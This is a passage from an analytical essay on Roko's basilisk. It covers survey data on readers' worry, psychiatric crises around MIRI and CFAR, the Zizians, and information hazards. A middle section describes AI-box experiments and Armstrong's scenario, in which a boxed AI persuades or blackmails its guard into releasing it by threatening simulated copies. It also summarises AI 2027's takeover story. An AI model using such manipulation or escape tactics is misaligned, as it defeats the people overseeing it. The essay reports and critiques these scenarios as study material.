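The wording probably explains this. Someone who spends a minute checking whether the argument works might reasonably tick "a minute", but would not normally call that anxiety. The organiser pointed out that even a second of anxiety counted, but respondents do not seem to have read the question so broadly. The number who reported anxiety (331) is much closer to the number who had worried for an hour or more (269). The share of respondents who worried about the basilisk can therefore be given as half, a fifth or a twentieth, depending on whether the question was about a passing thought, past anxiety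 or present worry.

Even the lowest of those figures may be slightly too high. Respondents had read the words "basilisk" and "worry" many times before they reached the question about present worry, and the organiser thought this alone might have unsettled a few. Thirteen people said they had worried for a month or longer, and four of them chose "years". Some may have been joking, but if even half were serious, a few people suffered for a long time over an argument that most readers dismissed in minutes.

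### Who was most likely to worry?

The organiser also asked about mental health in the survey, and so could check the remark, quoted in Slate, that belief in the basilisk might be a "referendum on autism". Autistic respondents were somewhat more likely to have felt anxious about it. Those with anxiety disorders were much more likely to have felt anxious, especially those with obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD). Respondents with schizophrenia seemed less likely to, which surprised the organiser, who warned that there might have been too few of them to tell.

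OCD involves recurring distressing thoughts, called obsessions, and things people do to relieve the distress, called compulsions. The basilisk is well suited to becoming an obsession because, under the argument, thinking about it creates the danger. A person who tries not to think about it has to keep checking whether they are thinking about it.

In *Reassurance Robots*, Barkhuff (2026) analysed 100 posts about AI from a Reddit forum for people with OCD and found new obsessions and compulsions involving tools such as ChatGPT. The study was exploratory and covered only people who chose to write about their condition, so it can't show how common such obsessions are. But together with the 2016 survey, its findings suggest that fear of the basilisk depends at least as much on a person's existing vulnerability as on the quality of Roko's reasoning.

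Refuting the argument may not always have helped, since some of the readers who emailed RationalWiki already knew the idea was silly. The site's editors say that you can't always reason your way out of things you did reason yourself into, but they also report that other readers had worked through the fear and calmed down. The ban kept rebuttals from anxious readers, though some of them had a greater need for anxiety treatment.

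### Did fear bring in money?

In the December 2010 discussion *How To Lose 100 Karma In 6 Hours*, one member asked, as a test of belief, what concrete actions anyone had taken because of the basilisk. He said that if people had made material sacrifices, he would take it seriously, if only for its effect on the human mind. The obvious sacrifice to look for was giving money to Yudkowsky's institute, which critics had long suggested profited from the fear.

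The survey provides some support for this. People who called the argument correct were about twice as likely as others to have donated to MIRI, and so were people who had ever worried about it. The organiser thought the link between worry and donating was the best evidence in the survey that MIRI benefited.

The amounts make the critics' explanation less likely. The believers made up 5% of the respondents and gave about $6,600, roughly 5% of all the money reported. Among people who had worried, the most common donation was $10. Roko's AI was supposed to punish anyone who gave less than all their disposable income, so a frightened donor who sent $10 would have shown that they understood the threat and defied it.

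A simpler explanation is that people who take AI risk seriously are more likely both to donate to MIRI and to worry a little about a story involving a dangerous AI. The organiser preferred this explanation but admitted that the survey could not test it, because worry about the basilisk is itself a worry about AI. One person lying about a large donation could also have changed the totals. To separate the two explanations, the organiser would have needed to know whether people began donating before or after hearing of the basilisk.

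### The nightmares at SIAI

The best-known report of harm is Roko's remark about a person at SIAI who had "terrible nightmares" about the idea. In 2021 a newcomer to the subject read Wikipedia's stronger claim, that some readers had suffered "nervous breakdowns", and asked a Berkeley rationalist forum whether it was a joke. Several people replied, some angrily, that the claim was false, but none could offer evidence that Wikipedia would accept. The newcomer then asked LessWrong.

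The newcomer wanted a statement from Yudkowsky denying that breakdowns had played any part in his decision, and said the claim could not be removed from the page without one. The former Wikipedia administrator who had checked the article's sources replied that Wikipedia requires evidence to include a claim, not to remove an unsupported one. Another member pointed out that nobody can cite Yudkowsky not saying something.

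One participant then contacted the person he believed Roko had been writing about and passed on a reply. The person confirmed having been anxious at times about timeless decision theory, acausal blackmail and the possibility of living in a simulation, but not about "the Basilisk" in particular. The anxiety occurred during a visiting fellowship at SIAI in 2009 and 2010, and also earlier. The person said that it never amounted to a nervous breakdown, that an observer would have noticed little unusual, and that it had faded and caused no trouble for about a decade.

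If this is the right person, Roko's post did not cause the most often repeated example of harm attributed to it, because the nightmares had already happened when he wrote about them. They are evidence that the ideas behind the basilisk were frightening someone at SIAI before the public had heard of it, which fits RationalWiki's report that people there were actively discussing something like it by July 2010. The reply is also a memory more than ten years old, from someone who understandably wants to play the episode down, and "terrible nightmares" sounds worse than what the reply describes.

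Another member observed that one person had become "some", and then "a seemingly significant portion" of the community. A third said he had never heard of anyone having a particularly strong emotional reaction to the basilisk, and that almost everyone he had met in the community found it neither interesting nor dangerous. He was probably right about the people he had met, but the older discussions contain several accounts of such reactions.

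### What members said about themselves

The clearest of these came from the member who had become severely distressed in 2010 after learning that Yudkowsky had censored the post. He had taken part in the SL4 discussions where similar ideas first appeared, and he apologised for doing so with "fairly callous abandon", on the assumption that people who could not cope with the ideas were responsible for their own trouble. He now found that meditation and an anti-anxiety drug helped, and he had come to think the idea was unsound.

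In the same discussion, Yudkowsky warned about the danger to people with OCD and said he knew of at least two such cases. He did not identify them, and it is unclear whether the member just described was one of them. Other members expressed milder regrets. One had looked at the post because not knowing its contents made him nervous. He wished he had left it alone, but it worried him far less than the ordinary ways an AI might go wrong.

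Calm belief in the threat was much rarer, but one reader expressed it years later. This person expected a "non-negligible probability of being tortured horribly" for knowing the argument, but was not sure whether to regret knowing it. The reader supposed that a friendly AI would find a way to make everyone think the torture had happened without carrying it out. Other people became severely distressed even though they did not think the threat was sound.

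The accounts from 2010 and the emails that RationalWiki's editors reported leave little doubt that some people suffered, but they also suggest that the number was small. When a member proposed a private group for sharing dangerous ideas, another replied, in *on the resolution of frightening paradoxes and inferences*, that mental illness of any kind was "hugely" more common, even on LessWrong, than distress of this sort. The survey supports him. Its organiser found that respondents were at noticeably higher risk of autism, attention deficit disorder and depression than the general public, and these conditions affected many more of them than any lasting fear of the basilisk.

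Members discussing the Wikipedia article also thought that psychological problems were more common among rationalists than elsewhere. One suggested that the community attracted people with these problems rather than causing them, since people who are unhappy with how their minds work have a good reason to read about how minds work. That could well be true of most members even if the community made some of them worse, and by then a former MIRI researcher had said publicly that it had made her worse.

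### Breakdowns around MIRI and CFAR

In October 2021 the researcher, who had worked at MIRI from 2015 to 2017, published *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR*. She was responding to a similar account by a former member of Leverage Research, another organisation linked to the community. CFAR, the Center for Applied Rationality, is a Berkeley non-profit that taught reasoning skills at workshops and had close ties to MIRI.

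She had a psychotic break in October 2017, after taking psychedelics to try to fix several psychological problems at once. She spent one to two weeks in a psychiatric hospital and two more in a halfway house, then had months of severe depression. During the psychosis she believed that she was intrinsically evil, had destroyed significant parts of the world and was in a hell of her own making. For several days she barely moved, for fear of hurting the people around her.

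She knew of at least three other people in the circle around MIRI and CFAR who had needed psychiatric hospital care. At least one of them had also worked at MIRI for a significant time. Another person, who had attended several CFAR events, became paranoid, attacked a mental health worker, took the worker's car and went to jail.

The researcher attributed much of this to the atmosphere at work. Around 2017, MIRI's leaders came to expect powerful AI soon and became secretive. They told researchers not to ask each other what they were working on, and discouraged her from publishing an estimate of when such AI would arrive, in case publishing it made the AI arrive sooner. She suggested it was unsurprising that, after a year of hearing that a blog post might help destroy the world, she had come to believe she could destroy it by thinking.

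In a second account, *Occupational Infohazards*, she wrote that "thinking about extreme AI torture scenarios was part of my job". Her colleagues discussed an AI with human values exactly reversed that would build the worst hell it could, and an AI that understood human values just well enough to keep people alive in terrible conditions. She said MIRI's leaders were also studying mathematical models of agents that make binding threats and extort each other, and treated the details as too dangerous to share. Her colleagues thought the torture scenarios were unlikely, but bad enough to influence their plans. She saw her delusion that she had created hell as a natural extension of this work.

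Some of this resembles the basilisk, and some of the same people had discussed both. When she became afraid that a MIRI executive might kill her, she found herself working out how different decision theories would respond to a threat from someone with a gun. But her main delusion was that she herself was doing harm, whereas readers frightened by Roko's post expected a future AI to torture them for doing too little.

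Scott Alexander disputed her explanation in a comment. By her account, the comment's score rose to 382 while her post's fell from over 200 to 61. She summarises him as saying that she had left out the influence of one of her associates, and that this man encouraged people to free their minds with psychedelics and made them paranoid about MIRI and CFAR. He thought most of the local cases of psychosis involved people close either to this man or to a group around a blogger called Ziz.

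She answered that she had been taking psychedelics before she talked to him at length, and had already felt that people at work were treating her badly. At least two other former MIRI employees had become psychotic but had little to do with him or Ziz. Two people who knew him well and had been psychotic said he was not the main cause. A third person, who had hardly spoken to him, said that a fixation on him had helped to set off his own illness. She guessed that two senior figures at MIRI had each contributed more to her breakdown than he had, but she was very unsure and doubted that blaming individuals made sense.

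Both explanations could be partly right. Psychedelics, lack of sleep and a frightening job can all make a vulnerable person worse, and she reported all three. Nobody could supply a comparison. Four hospital stays would be alarming in a group of 50 but much less so in a group of 2,000, and she thought the circle had no clear boundary. She also believed that ordinary companies often damage their employees, which makes it harder to say how much of the damage came from ideas about AI.

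### The Zizians

Ziz was the pen name of Ziz LaSota, a blogger who broke with the rationalists in the late 2010s and accused CFAR and MIRI of corruption. The people around her became known as the Zizians. *Occupational Infohazards* describes them as trying to free each other from social conditioning and act only on their own deepest values. They sorted people into the "good", who wanted to benefit all sentient beings, and those who were selfish but willing to cooperate with anyone who reasoned as they did. They named the second type after timeless decision theory. Most were vegan because they counted animals among the beings that mattered. They also thought the halves of a brain were two separate people, who might have different values.

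LaSota also feared torture by AI. In a blog passage that The New York Times quoted in 2025, she wrote that she had come to believe that if she kept trying to save the world, she would be "tortured until the end of the universe" by an alliance of all unfriendly AIs. She imagined hostile AIs punishing her for working against them, whereas Roko had imagined a friendly AI punishing people who did too little to bring it about. Someone who gave in to Roko's AI would do more to help build a friendly superintelligence, while giving in to LaSota's would have the opposite effect.

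In 2019 LaSota and several others went to a CFAR event in masks and handed out pamphlets attacking the two organisations. The venue's staff called the police, who sent an armed team and arrested the protesters. The former MIRI researcher first heard that someone linked to CFAR had told the police the protesters had a gun, which they did not. She later learned that the venue's staff had made the call, though a CFAR executive had previously contacted the police about the group.

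By then most of the Berkeley rationalists wanted nothing to do with the group. In early 2023 a member posted a public warning about LaSota on LessWrong. The researcher thought this rejection allowed the community to escape too much of the blame. She said its leaders had encouraged LaSota to consider whether she might do the world more harm than good. She called the focus on outcasts scapegoating, because more respectable people had encouraged similar ideas. Her criticism has some merit when it comes to the ideas, but people aren't responsible for what someone else does with decision theory just because they share an interest in it.

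Two people connected with the group, both long-standing LessWrong contributors, died by suicide. LaSota called the circumstances of the first death an information hazard and made the researcher promise secrecy before telling her about it. In LaSota's version, the person believed that the two halves of their brain were in conflict, and that one had committed to ending both their lives under certain conditions. Another LessWrong member said the person was in Poland at the time, not with LaSota. The researcher came to think that she had helped to hide how someone died, and that the idea of an information hazard had made this seem responsible.

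The second person had published an essay on suicidal thoughts, evil, domination and Roko's basilisk some months before dying in 2020. This is the closest connection anyone has found between the basilisk and a death, but the essay can't show which of these ideas mattered or whether an existing illness had drawn the writer to all of them. When the researcher linked to the essay in her first account, the only response she noticed was from someone pointing out that no central figure at MIRI had invented the basilisk.

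The group became widely known in January 2025, after two killings. An attacker stabbed an elderly landlord to death in Vallejo, California, and three days later a US Border Patrol agent died in a shoot-out in Vermont. Prosecutors charged one person over each killing, and news reports linked both to LaSota's circle. Police in Maryland arrested LaSota that February. The charges she faced there in 2025 were for trespassing, obstructing the police and weapons offences, and none were for killing anyone. Prosecutors still have to prove a charge, and reports that someone belonged to a loose circle of friends and readers are even weaker evidence of guilt.

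The basilisk does little to explain the violence. Killing a landlord or a border guard would do nothing to speed the creation of the AI in Roko's argument. LaSota's beliefs about decision theory, animals and divided brains were much more unusual than her knowledge of that argument, which at least 1,521 respondents to the 2016 survey shared. Isolation, conflict with the police and loyalty within a small group are more ordinary explanations, and they would apply equally to a group that had never heard of AI.

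## How did the same communities treat other frightening AI scenarios?

Rationalists discussed many frightening AI scenarios before, during and after the ban, including one in which an AI tortures copies of its guard. Six of these, dating from 2002 to 2025, are similar enough to the basilisk to help explain why Yudkowsky treated Roko's post so differently.

### Talking a way out of the box

People worried about superintelligence have often suggested keeping it in a "box", a sealed computer that can affect the world only by exchanging text with its makers. Yudkowsky thought a superintelligence would persuade its guard to release it. When people told him that nothing an AI said could change their minds, he offered to play the AI and try to persuade them.

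In July 2002, Yudkowsky told the Extropians mailing list, an early forum for enthusiasts of futuristic technology, that he had twice played a confined AI trying to persuade a volunteer "gatekeeper" to let it out (*AI-Box Experiments*, 2002). Each game was a private chat lasting at least two hours. The gatekeeper could earn $10 in one game and $20 in the other by refusing, but both gatekeepers let him out.

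Under the rules Yudkowsky wrote up afterwards, the person playing the AI could lie and manipulate but could not offer real money or favours. The gatekeeper had to keep talking, but could refuse to release the AI for any reason or none. The players could reveal only the result unless both agreed to reveal more. When a list member asked to see the transcripts, Yudkowsky explained in *Re: AI-Box Experiments* (2002) that he didn't want readers to say, "Oh, well, I wouldn't have been convinced by that." He added, presumably as a joke, that he did not want anyone else to know "the human root password".

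This secrecy made the experiments famous and weakened them as evidence. Users of the comedy forum Something Awful could not understand why anyone would give up $10 they could win by typing "No" every few minutes, and one called Yudkowsky the scariest person the internet had ever introduced them to. RationalWiki's editors objected that hiding the record went against the scientific method. The programmer Hal Finney suggested letting people question the gatekeeper in public beforehand, so that everyone could see how determined the gatekeeper was.

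Yudkowsky called the results "strictly anecdotal evidence". He later played three more games, after people offered him stakes of up to $5,000. He won one and lost two, then stopped because he disliked the person he became when he was losing. Three wins in five games suggest that a clever person can talk some people into opening the box, but they are little help in estimating how often a real AI would succeed.

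Anyone could still guess at the winning argument, and other people ran their own games. In the comments on *A few misconceptions surrounding Roko's basilisk*, one member said that, as far as he knew, at least one gatekeeper had given in when threatened with the torture of simulated copies of himself. He thought people should learn about such arguments in advance, because a gatekeeper hearing one for the first time might panic. If he was right, the ban was making future gatekeepers easier to manipulate.

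### A mugger with magic powers

Yudkowsky published *Pascal's Mugging* on Overcoming Bias in October 2007. In it, a stranger demands five dollars and threatens, if refused, to use "magic powers from outside the Matrix" to simulate and kill 3↑↑↑↑3 people. In this notation for enormous numbers, 3↑3 is 27, 3↑↑3 is 3<sup>27</sup>, or 7,625,597,484,987, and 3↑↑↑3 is a tower of powers of three with that many levels. 3↑↑↑↑3 is far larger still.

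The stranger is almost certainly lying, but the probability that the threat is real may not be small enough to offset the number of victims. One standard method gives a hypothesis that takes *n* bits of computer code to describe a starting probability of about 2<sup>−*n*</sup>. Adding an arrow takes only a few more bits, so it makes the threat slightly less probable while vastly increasing the number of victims. Someone who multiplies the probability by the number of victims should therefore apparently pay the stranger.

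Yudkowsky said he would sooner question his grasp of rationality than give the mugger the money. But he worried that an AI would not dismiss the threat unless its designers had given it a reason to. He had no solution and invited philosophers to find one.

Some readers objected, as Yudkowsky later did to Roko, that opposite possibilities cancel out. Others replied that people keep their word slightly more often than chance, and that even this small difference matters when so many lives are at stake. One commenter answered that anyone who reasoned this way could be exploited by any stranger who named a big number. Robin Hanson suggested that a random person is very unlikely to have power over so many others. If the probability of having such power falls in proportion to the number of victims, the expected number of deaths stops growing. Yudkowsky later objected that this rule would require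 someone who really could affect that many people to disbelieve even overwhelming evidence of it.

The problem reached academic philosophy in 2009, when the journal *Analysis* published Bostrom's short dialogue *Pascal's mugging*. Bostrom replaced the threat with a promise of enormous rewards, and his Pascal hands over his wallet. By 2015 the name was so popular that the LessWrong post *Probabilities Small Enough To Ignore* criticized a "bastardized version", in which people applied it to any argument with low odds and huge stakes.

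Yudkowsky had considered whether his own post might be dangerous because an "Unseen Magical Prankster" might take it literally, but he published it anyway. In 2010 he deleted Roko's post partly because of a comparably remote possibility, that distant superintelligences might gain a motive to carry out threats.

### Torturing the guard's copies

Stuart Armstrong added a threat to the AI-box scenario in "The AI in a box boxes you", which he posted on LessWrong less than six months before Roko's post. The AI tells its guard, Dave, that unless he releases it, it will create several million conscious copies of him, all in exactly the situation he was in five minutes ago. If a copy also refuses to release it, the AI will torture that copy for a thousand subjective years. It then asks Dave how certain he is that he is outside the box.

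If there are three million copies and one original, and none of them can tell which he is, Dave's chance of being the original is 1 in 3,000,001. The philosopher Adam Elga had already published a paper about a similar case, in which Dr. Evil learns that someone has made a duplicate of him and will torture it unless it surrenders. Elga concluded that Dr. Evil should surrender. When a LessWrong member quoted this, another replied that Elga was wrong to recommend giving in to threats at all.

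Many of the replies were jokes. One member was disappointed that the title did not begin with "In Soviet Russia", and another wanted to call the torture of copies "soul eating". Members also raised practical objections. They argued that an AI could hardly learn enough from a text conversation to reconstruct a person, and that if it could predict Dave that well, it would know whether he would press the reset button.

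A commenter who was evidently Yudkowsky wrote that the obvious answer was to ignore blackmail and accept mutually beneficial trades, though he did not know how to derive it. He gave Roko's readers the same advice that July. Someone recalled a whiteboard at a house SIAI used, with the words "The Singularity Institute does NOT negotiate with counterfactual terrorists".

One member suggested that Dave could counter the threat with a promise. Once he had a friendly superintelligence, he would ask it to simulate far more copies of him and give every copy that refused a surprise party and a blissful life. If the friendly AI made three billion copies and the boxed AI made three million, a Dave who refused would be a thousand times more likely to get the party than the torture.

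Another commenter came very close to Roko's idea, pointing out that the AI did not need to torture anyone while it was in the box, because it could resolve to punish Dave later if it escaped some other way. Other AIs with the same goals might also punish him on its behalf. The comment is still on the site. Members were still adding to the discussion in July 2012, two years into the ban, so the ban did not cover every conversation about AIs that torture people.

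Journalists also took Armstrong's scenario fairly seriously. BetaNews' *AI to humanity* (2015) introduced it through Descartes and *The Matrix*. Vice's *How a Superintelligent AI Could Convince You That You're a Simulation* described a version with a trillion copies and euphoria for those who opened the box. It said readers' best hope might be a policy of ignoring such blackmail, and it described MIRI's staff as scientists. After the 2014 comic about the box and the basilisk, a LessWrong member suggested in *xkcd on the AI box experiment* that the site offer visitors its more accessible articles on AI boxing. Another wanted to tell them, "Yes, yes, the basilisk. But check out these awesome math problems."

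### Guidelines for writing about suffering

In a comment on Armstrong's post, Wei Dai worried that AIs with good values would be easy to extort. A hostile AI could threaten to torture simulated people, and a friendly AI would want to protect them, while an AI that cared only about making paperclips would be indifferent. This concern later became part of the study of suffering risks, or s-risks, which are risks of suffering on an astronomical scale.

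By 2019 researchers were being paid to study such threats. The Effective Altruism Foundation, a charity that worked on s-risks, reported in *Effective Altruism Foundation plans for 2020* that threats by powerful AIs against altruistic values might be among the largest sources of expected suffering. One reader commented, "Thanks, this is pretty horrifying." In May 2019 the charity held a workshop for 21 researchers from organisations including DeepMind, OpenAI and MIRI. It also circulated nine papers privately among people who attended its workshops.

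EAF restricted what its researchers published, but for a different reason from Yudkowsky's. In *EAF's Guidelines for Discussing Astronomical Stakes* (2019), Vollmer, Torges and colleagues worried mainly that readers might hurt other people. They thought someone could be dangerous if he believed that the future will contain more bad than good, that he should maximise value even against the views of almost everyone else, and that he should act on ideas literally. Such a person might decide that human extinction would be a mercy and try to cause it.

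They therefore advised authors to write about practical ways to reduce s-risks and not to say the future would be bad overall. They also advised them to present opposing arguments, encourage compromise and put vivid descriptions of suffering in context. Authors could share riskier texts privately with other researchers. Under the guidelines, authors were not to lie, and were to choose honesty if it conflicted with cooperation.

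In *Guidelines for Discussing Longtermism and Existential Risks*, Beckstead (2019) gave complementary advice to people mainly concerned about human extinction. He asked them to admit that humanity might survive and still have a terrible future. MIRI, Bostrom and several others endorsed his guidelines, which he did not originally intend to publish.

Simon Knutsson, a philosopher who had worked for EAF's research institute, thought the two documents were an attempt to suppress pessimistic views. Knutsson (2019) pointed out that Beckstead was also an investigator for a $1,000,000 grant to EAF that July from the Open Philanthropy Project, a large funder. He gathered from an EAF manager that the charity might not have received the grant without its guidelines. Another manager had asked whether he would change the title or abstract of his forthcoming paper, "The World Destruction Argument". Knutsson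 asked both organisations whether the grant had depended on the guidelines, and neither answered.

On the EA Forum, one commenter on *Problems in effective altruism and what to do about them* called Knutsson's complaints a "trumped up and petty drama piece" and thought it very reasonable to discourage people from trying to end the world. Another, commenting on EAF's plans, thought the two sets of guidelines were a somewhat uneven trade because authors worried about suffering had to present arguments against their own values, while the other side mostly had to mention dangers it should already have cared about. EAF replied that both sets asked for similar acknowledgements of doubt, and it published both.

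Knutsson's suspicion that the funder had bought silence was understandable, though he did not prove it. The guidelines were much milder than the ban because they gave reasons and left most authors free to ignore them. But EAF and Beckstead kept them private at first, which made ordinary editorial advice look like a secret agreement.

### Dying with dignity

In *Practically a Book Review*, Scott Alexander described Yudkowsky as going about "Cassandra-like", telling other AI safety researchers that their plans would fail. On 1 April 2022 Yudkowsky went further, announcing on LessWrong that MIRI had a new strategy, "Death With Dignity". He wrote that humanity would not solve the problem of making superintelligence safe, or try very hard to, so MIRI would help humanity die with slightly more dignity.

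Yudkowsky measured dignity by the logarithm of humanity's odds of survival. If *p* is the probability of survival, the odds are *p*/(1 − *p*), and doubling them adds one bit of dignity. Raising the probability from 1% to 2% adds about 1.01 bits, while raising it from 50% to 51% adds only about 0.06. A researcher who thought the situation nearly hopeless could therefore still value a small improvement highly. He said that dying with dignity did not mean giving up, because giving up would not improve the odds.

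He also answered an imaginary reader who hoped the post was an April Fool's joke, saying that it was, but that it was also a preview of something he might have to say later. Many readers took it seriously, and it became one of the highest-scoring posts in the forum's history. Some replied that it had left them in despair. A popular reply by a user called AI_WAIFU swore at the idea of describing the work as helping humanity to die. Another member, Jeffrey Ladish, urged people to "play to your outs", a card-game term for assuming that the card you need is still in the deck and playing to win if it comes. The moderators left the post and the discussion up.

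### AI 2027

In April 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and three others published "AI 2027", a month-by-month story about a fictional American company whose AI takes over its research. In one ending, the United States races against China and the AI kills almost everyone. In the other, the company slows down and people keep control, though very few of them hold power. Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, had earlier received a grant from EAF's fund and written about agents that race to commit to threats.

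The authors promoted the scenario widely and invited criticism. US Vice President JD Vance said he had read it. On LessWrong, a writer called titotal posted a long critique of the mathematics behind its dates. Saffron Huang, a researcher at Anthropic, objected that the authors were making the outcome they feared more likely by presenting it as hard to avoid. Officials who believe a race with China is inevitable may well start one. Huang was concerned about the effect on human readers, while other critics worry that AI models will learn from such stories.

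The authors hoped that describing the disaster would help people avoid it. In November 2026, they moved their forecasts earlier, but that is not evidence for Huang's charge. To show that the story helped cause a race, a critic would need an example of a company or government that sped up because of it.

### Why only the basilisk?

| Scenario | Year | Threat | Aimed at the reader? | Restricted? | Reception |
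|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI-box experiments | 2002 | An AI persuades its guard to release it | No | Transcripts only | Fascination, and complaints about secrecy |
| Pascal's mugging | 2007 | A stranger will kill a vast number of people unless he gets $5 | No | No | Long debate, taken up by philosophers |
| Armstrong's boxed AI | February 2010 | An AI will torture copies of its guard | Only if the reader guards an AI | No | Jokes and decision theory |
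| Roko's basilisk | July 2010 | A future AI will punish people who knew of it and did not help enough | Yes | Deletion and a ban of about five years | Mostly rejection, some distress, later ridicule |
| S-risks | 2019 (guidelines) | AI causes astronomical suffering | No | Guidelines for authors | Funded research, and a dispute over the guidelines |
| "Death With Dignity" | 2022 | AI almost certainly kills everyone | Only as one of everyone | No | High score, despair and defiance |
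| "AI 2027" | 2025 | A race to build AI may kill almost everyone | Only as one of everyone | No | Wide publicity and technical criticism |

Yudkowsky wrote three of the six other scenarios, so he was unlikely to delete them. He did not control what EAF published, and by the time of "AI 2027" a different team had been running LessWrong for years. Armstrong's post is therefore the best comparison, because it appeared on the same forum, under the same moderator, only months before Roko's.

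The clearest difference between the two posts is whom their AIs threatened. Armstrong's AI could threaten only someone who was guarding it, and no reader was doing that. Roko's threatened people who knew about existential risk and had not given everything they could, which described much of his audience. If his argument worked, reading it also put them in greater danger. None of the other scenarios became more dangerous to people who read about them. "Death With Dignity" told readers they would probably die, but reading it did not change their chances.

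Distress also seems to have mattered, since Roko, unlike Armstrong, reported that someone had nightmares. But distress alone can't be enough to get a post removed, because "Death With Dignity" upset readers too. Yudkowsky evidently thought people needed to hear that bad news, but he saw no benefit to anyone in reading Roko's post. The moderators in 2022 may also have been more tolerant than Yudkowsky was in 2010.

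Roko's apparent belief in the threat helps to explain Yudkowsky's anger. Armstrong had only offered a puzzle. "AI 2027" was also a sincere warning, but it was meant to make readers safer by telling them about the danger. It is hard to separate Roko's belief from the threat to his readers as explanations for the anger, because his post is the only one of the seven that combined them.

Yudkowsky's mood that day is a weaker explanation for the ban. It probably accounts for the insult and the capital letters, since he had calmly given Armstrong much the same advice about blackmail. Bensinger, who also blamed Yudkowsky's anger, hoped that he would have acted differently if he had thought the danger severe. But Yudkowsky was still defending the removal that December, and one day's anger doesn't explain a ban that lasted about five years.

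## When is it right to keep a dangerous idea quiet?

Yudkowsky deleted Roko's post on the principle that nobody should spread an idea that might hurt its readers and can't help them. Someone can accept this principle and still think the basilisk is nonsense. Academic work on potentially harmful ideas predates Roko's post. Bostrom's 2009 draft of *Information Hazards* opened with a line from Ecclesiastes, "he that increaseth knowledge increaseth sorrow". Bostrom wrote the draft at the Oxford institute that formally sponsored LessWrong.

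### Kinds of harmful knowledge

The published paper, *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011), covers only true information, and sorts the harm it can do into about thirty types. These are some of the main ones, with everyday examples, the last three of them Bostrom's own:

| Type | Source of the danger | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Data hazard | Specific details | A burglar learns the code for a house alarm |
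| Idea hazard | A general idea, without the details | A pupil hears that a fire alarm will stop an exam |
| Attention hazard | Notice drawn to something already public | A sign warns visitors that the back gate doesn't lock |
| Commitment hazard | Knowledge that weakens a person's position | The target of a blackmailer learns of the threat |
| Disappointment hazard | Bad news | A dying mother hears that her son has been killed in a war |
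| Spoiler hazard | The loss of suspense | Bostrom's grandfather hints at a football result before his father has watched the match |

If Roko's argument was sound, it was a commitment hazard, because blackmail can't influence someone who doesn't know about the threat. An unsound argument falls outside Bostrom's definition, though it could still upset people.

Another of Bostrom's types, the ideological hazard, may fit better. He imagines a man called Bob who believes every word of a scripture and means to obey it, but doesn't know that it tells him to drink sea water. Telling him this truth could kill him. A reader committed to TDT who hears that it seems to require giving in to an imaginary torturer is in a similar position. Bostrom thought that in some such cases the danger comes from knowing only part of the truth, so the best response may be to supply more of it. On LessWrong, that would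 have meant supplying the rebuttals, which Yudkowsky deleted along with the post.

Bostrom wrote that "in many cases, the best response is no response." He argued that information usually does so much good that people share too little of it, even allowing for the harm, and that ignorance has its own dangers. When something does need doing, people can censor the information, but they can also put less effort into finding it or present it in a safer form. He also warned that clumsy suppression often backfires, since an enemy who notices it will conclude that the secret is valuable. His example was *Spycatcher*, a "rather dull" book that became a bestseller after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it.

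### All risk and no benefit

Yudkowsky's principle can be written as a formula. Suppose *N* people read an idea, and each gains a benefit *b* and has a probability *q* of suffering a harm *H*. The expected value of letting them read it is *N* × (*b* − *qH*). If *b* is zero, the expected value is −*NqH*, which is a loss however small *q* is. This is why Yudkowsky could say in 2014 that it was irrelevant whether the basilisk was likely to be true.

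But the formula compares people reading the idea with people not reading it, while a moderator can only leave the post up or delete it, and deleting it may change the number of readers. If a visible deletion attracts ten times as many readers, the expected loss rises from *NqH* to 10*NqH*. With 1,000 readers and a one-in-a-million chance of harm to each, the expected number of victims goes from 0.001 to 0.01. With a one-in-a-hundred chance, it goes from 10 to 100. Deletion is ten times worse whether *q* is small or large, so a moderator can't defend it by saying that *q* might be large, and would do better to say nothing.

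A ban may also make each reader more likely to be harmed. One member had read Roko's post calmly and became distressed only on learning that Yudkowsky had censored it. If a ban brings in ten times as many readers and makes each three times as likely to suffer, the expected harm is thirty times as great.

A moderator doesn't know in advance whether deleting a post will cause a scandal. Suppose a deletion either works, and nobody else reads the post, or fails and brings in ten times as many readers. Deleting then reduces the expected harm only if the chance of failure is below one in ten. Houshalter's guess that censorship might work 99% of the time would easily meet that standard. A deletion with an angry message in capital letters, in front of people who had already read the post and could copy it, probably would not. Yudkowsky seems to agree. Bensinger's *A few misconceptions surrounding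 Roko's basilisk* quotes him as saying that if he had known how the affair would blow up, he would "obviously have kept my fingers quiescent".

The formula also depends on *b* being exactly zero. If readers gain anything, *q* matters again, and the post should stay up whenever *q* is less than *b*/*H*. Roko's post was of some use because it raised a possible flaw in a design for superintelligence. Bensinger thought the argument failed but still called it an "imaginative stab" at showing where current theories of rationality lead.

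Defending the deletion on the grounds that *H* is too large for any ordinary benefit to matter runs into the same problem as Pascal's mugging. Almost anything written about AI has some conceivable chance of contributing to a disaster, so anyone who applied the formula consistently would have to delete most of LessWrong or set a probability below which risks are ignored. Yudkowsky deleted very little, which suggests that he was relying on his judgement and that the formula describes only part of it.

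### Answering the idea instead

One commenter under Bensinger's post made a practical argument against suppression. A censored writer can post elsewhere on the internet, and someone else may think of the same idea independently. The commenter recommended developing a defence instead, "actually solving rather than suppressing the problem". This approach suits an idea like Roko's, which frightens people because it looks logical. Once somebody has found the flaw in the reasoning, most readers can stop worrying, although those with obsessive fears may need other help.

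Secrecy also makes mistakes harder to find. In 2014 Yudkowsky wrote that people with expert knowledge of such hazards should never discuss them, even to explain why a particular version fails, in case somebody finds a way to repair it. If experts follow this rule, outsiders can't tell a well-founded secret from a mistaken one. The experts are also worse off, because their reasoning is never seen by the people most likely to find an error in it.

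The person who suppresses an idea may also have a stake in the decision. Roko had used Yudkowsky's decision theory to attack Yudkowsky's plan for a good superintelligence, and Yudkowsky decided whether anyone could read the argument. There is no sign that he was trying to escape criticism, and the deletion hurt his institute far more than the post could have. But a moderator who did have something to hide could use the same rule. Bostrom observed that restrictions on information have often served special interests. He quoted Arthur Kantrowitz, who thought that people inside a secretive organisation gain status from the secrets they can see and so come to regard publication as a threat. Kantrowitz argued that openness would make a country stronger even militarily, at least in peacetime.

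Bostrom did not choose between openness and restraint, but he noted that perhaps the best argument for never suppressing anything itself rests on the claim that some knowledge does harm. The argument is that respect for the truth is fragile, and that people who see exceptions will start making their own.

### Ten careful people

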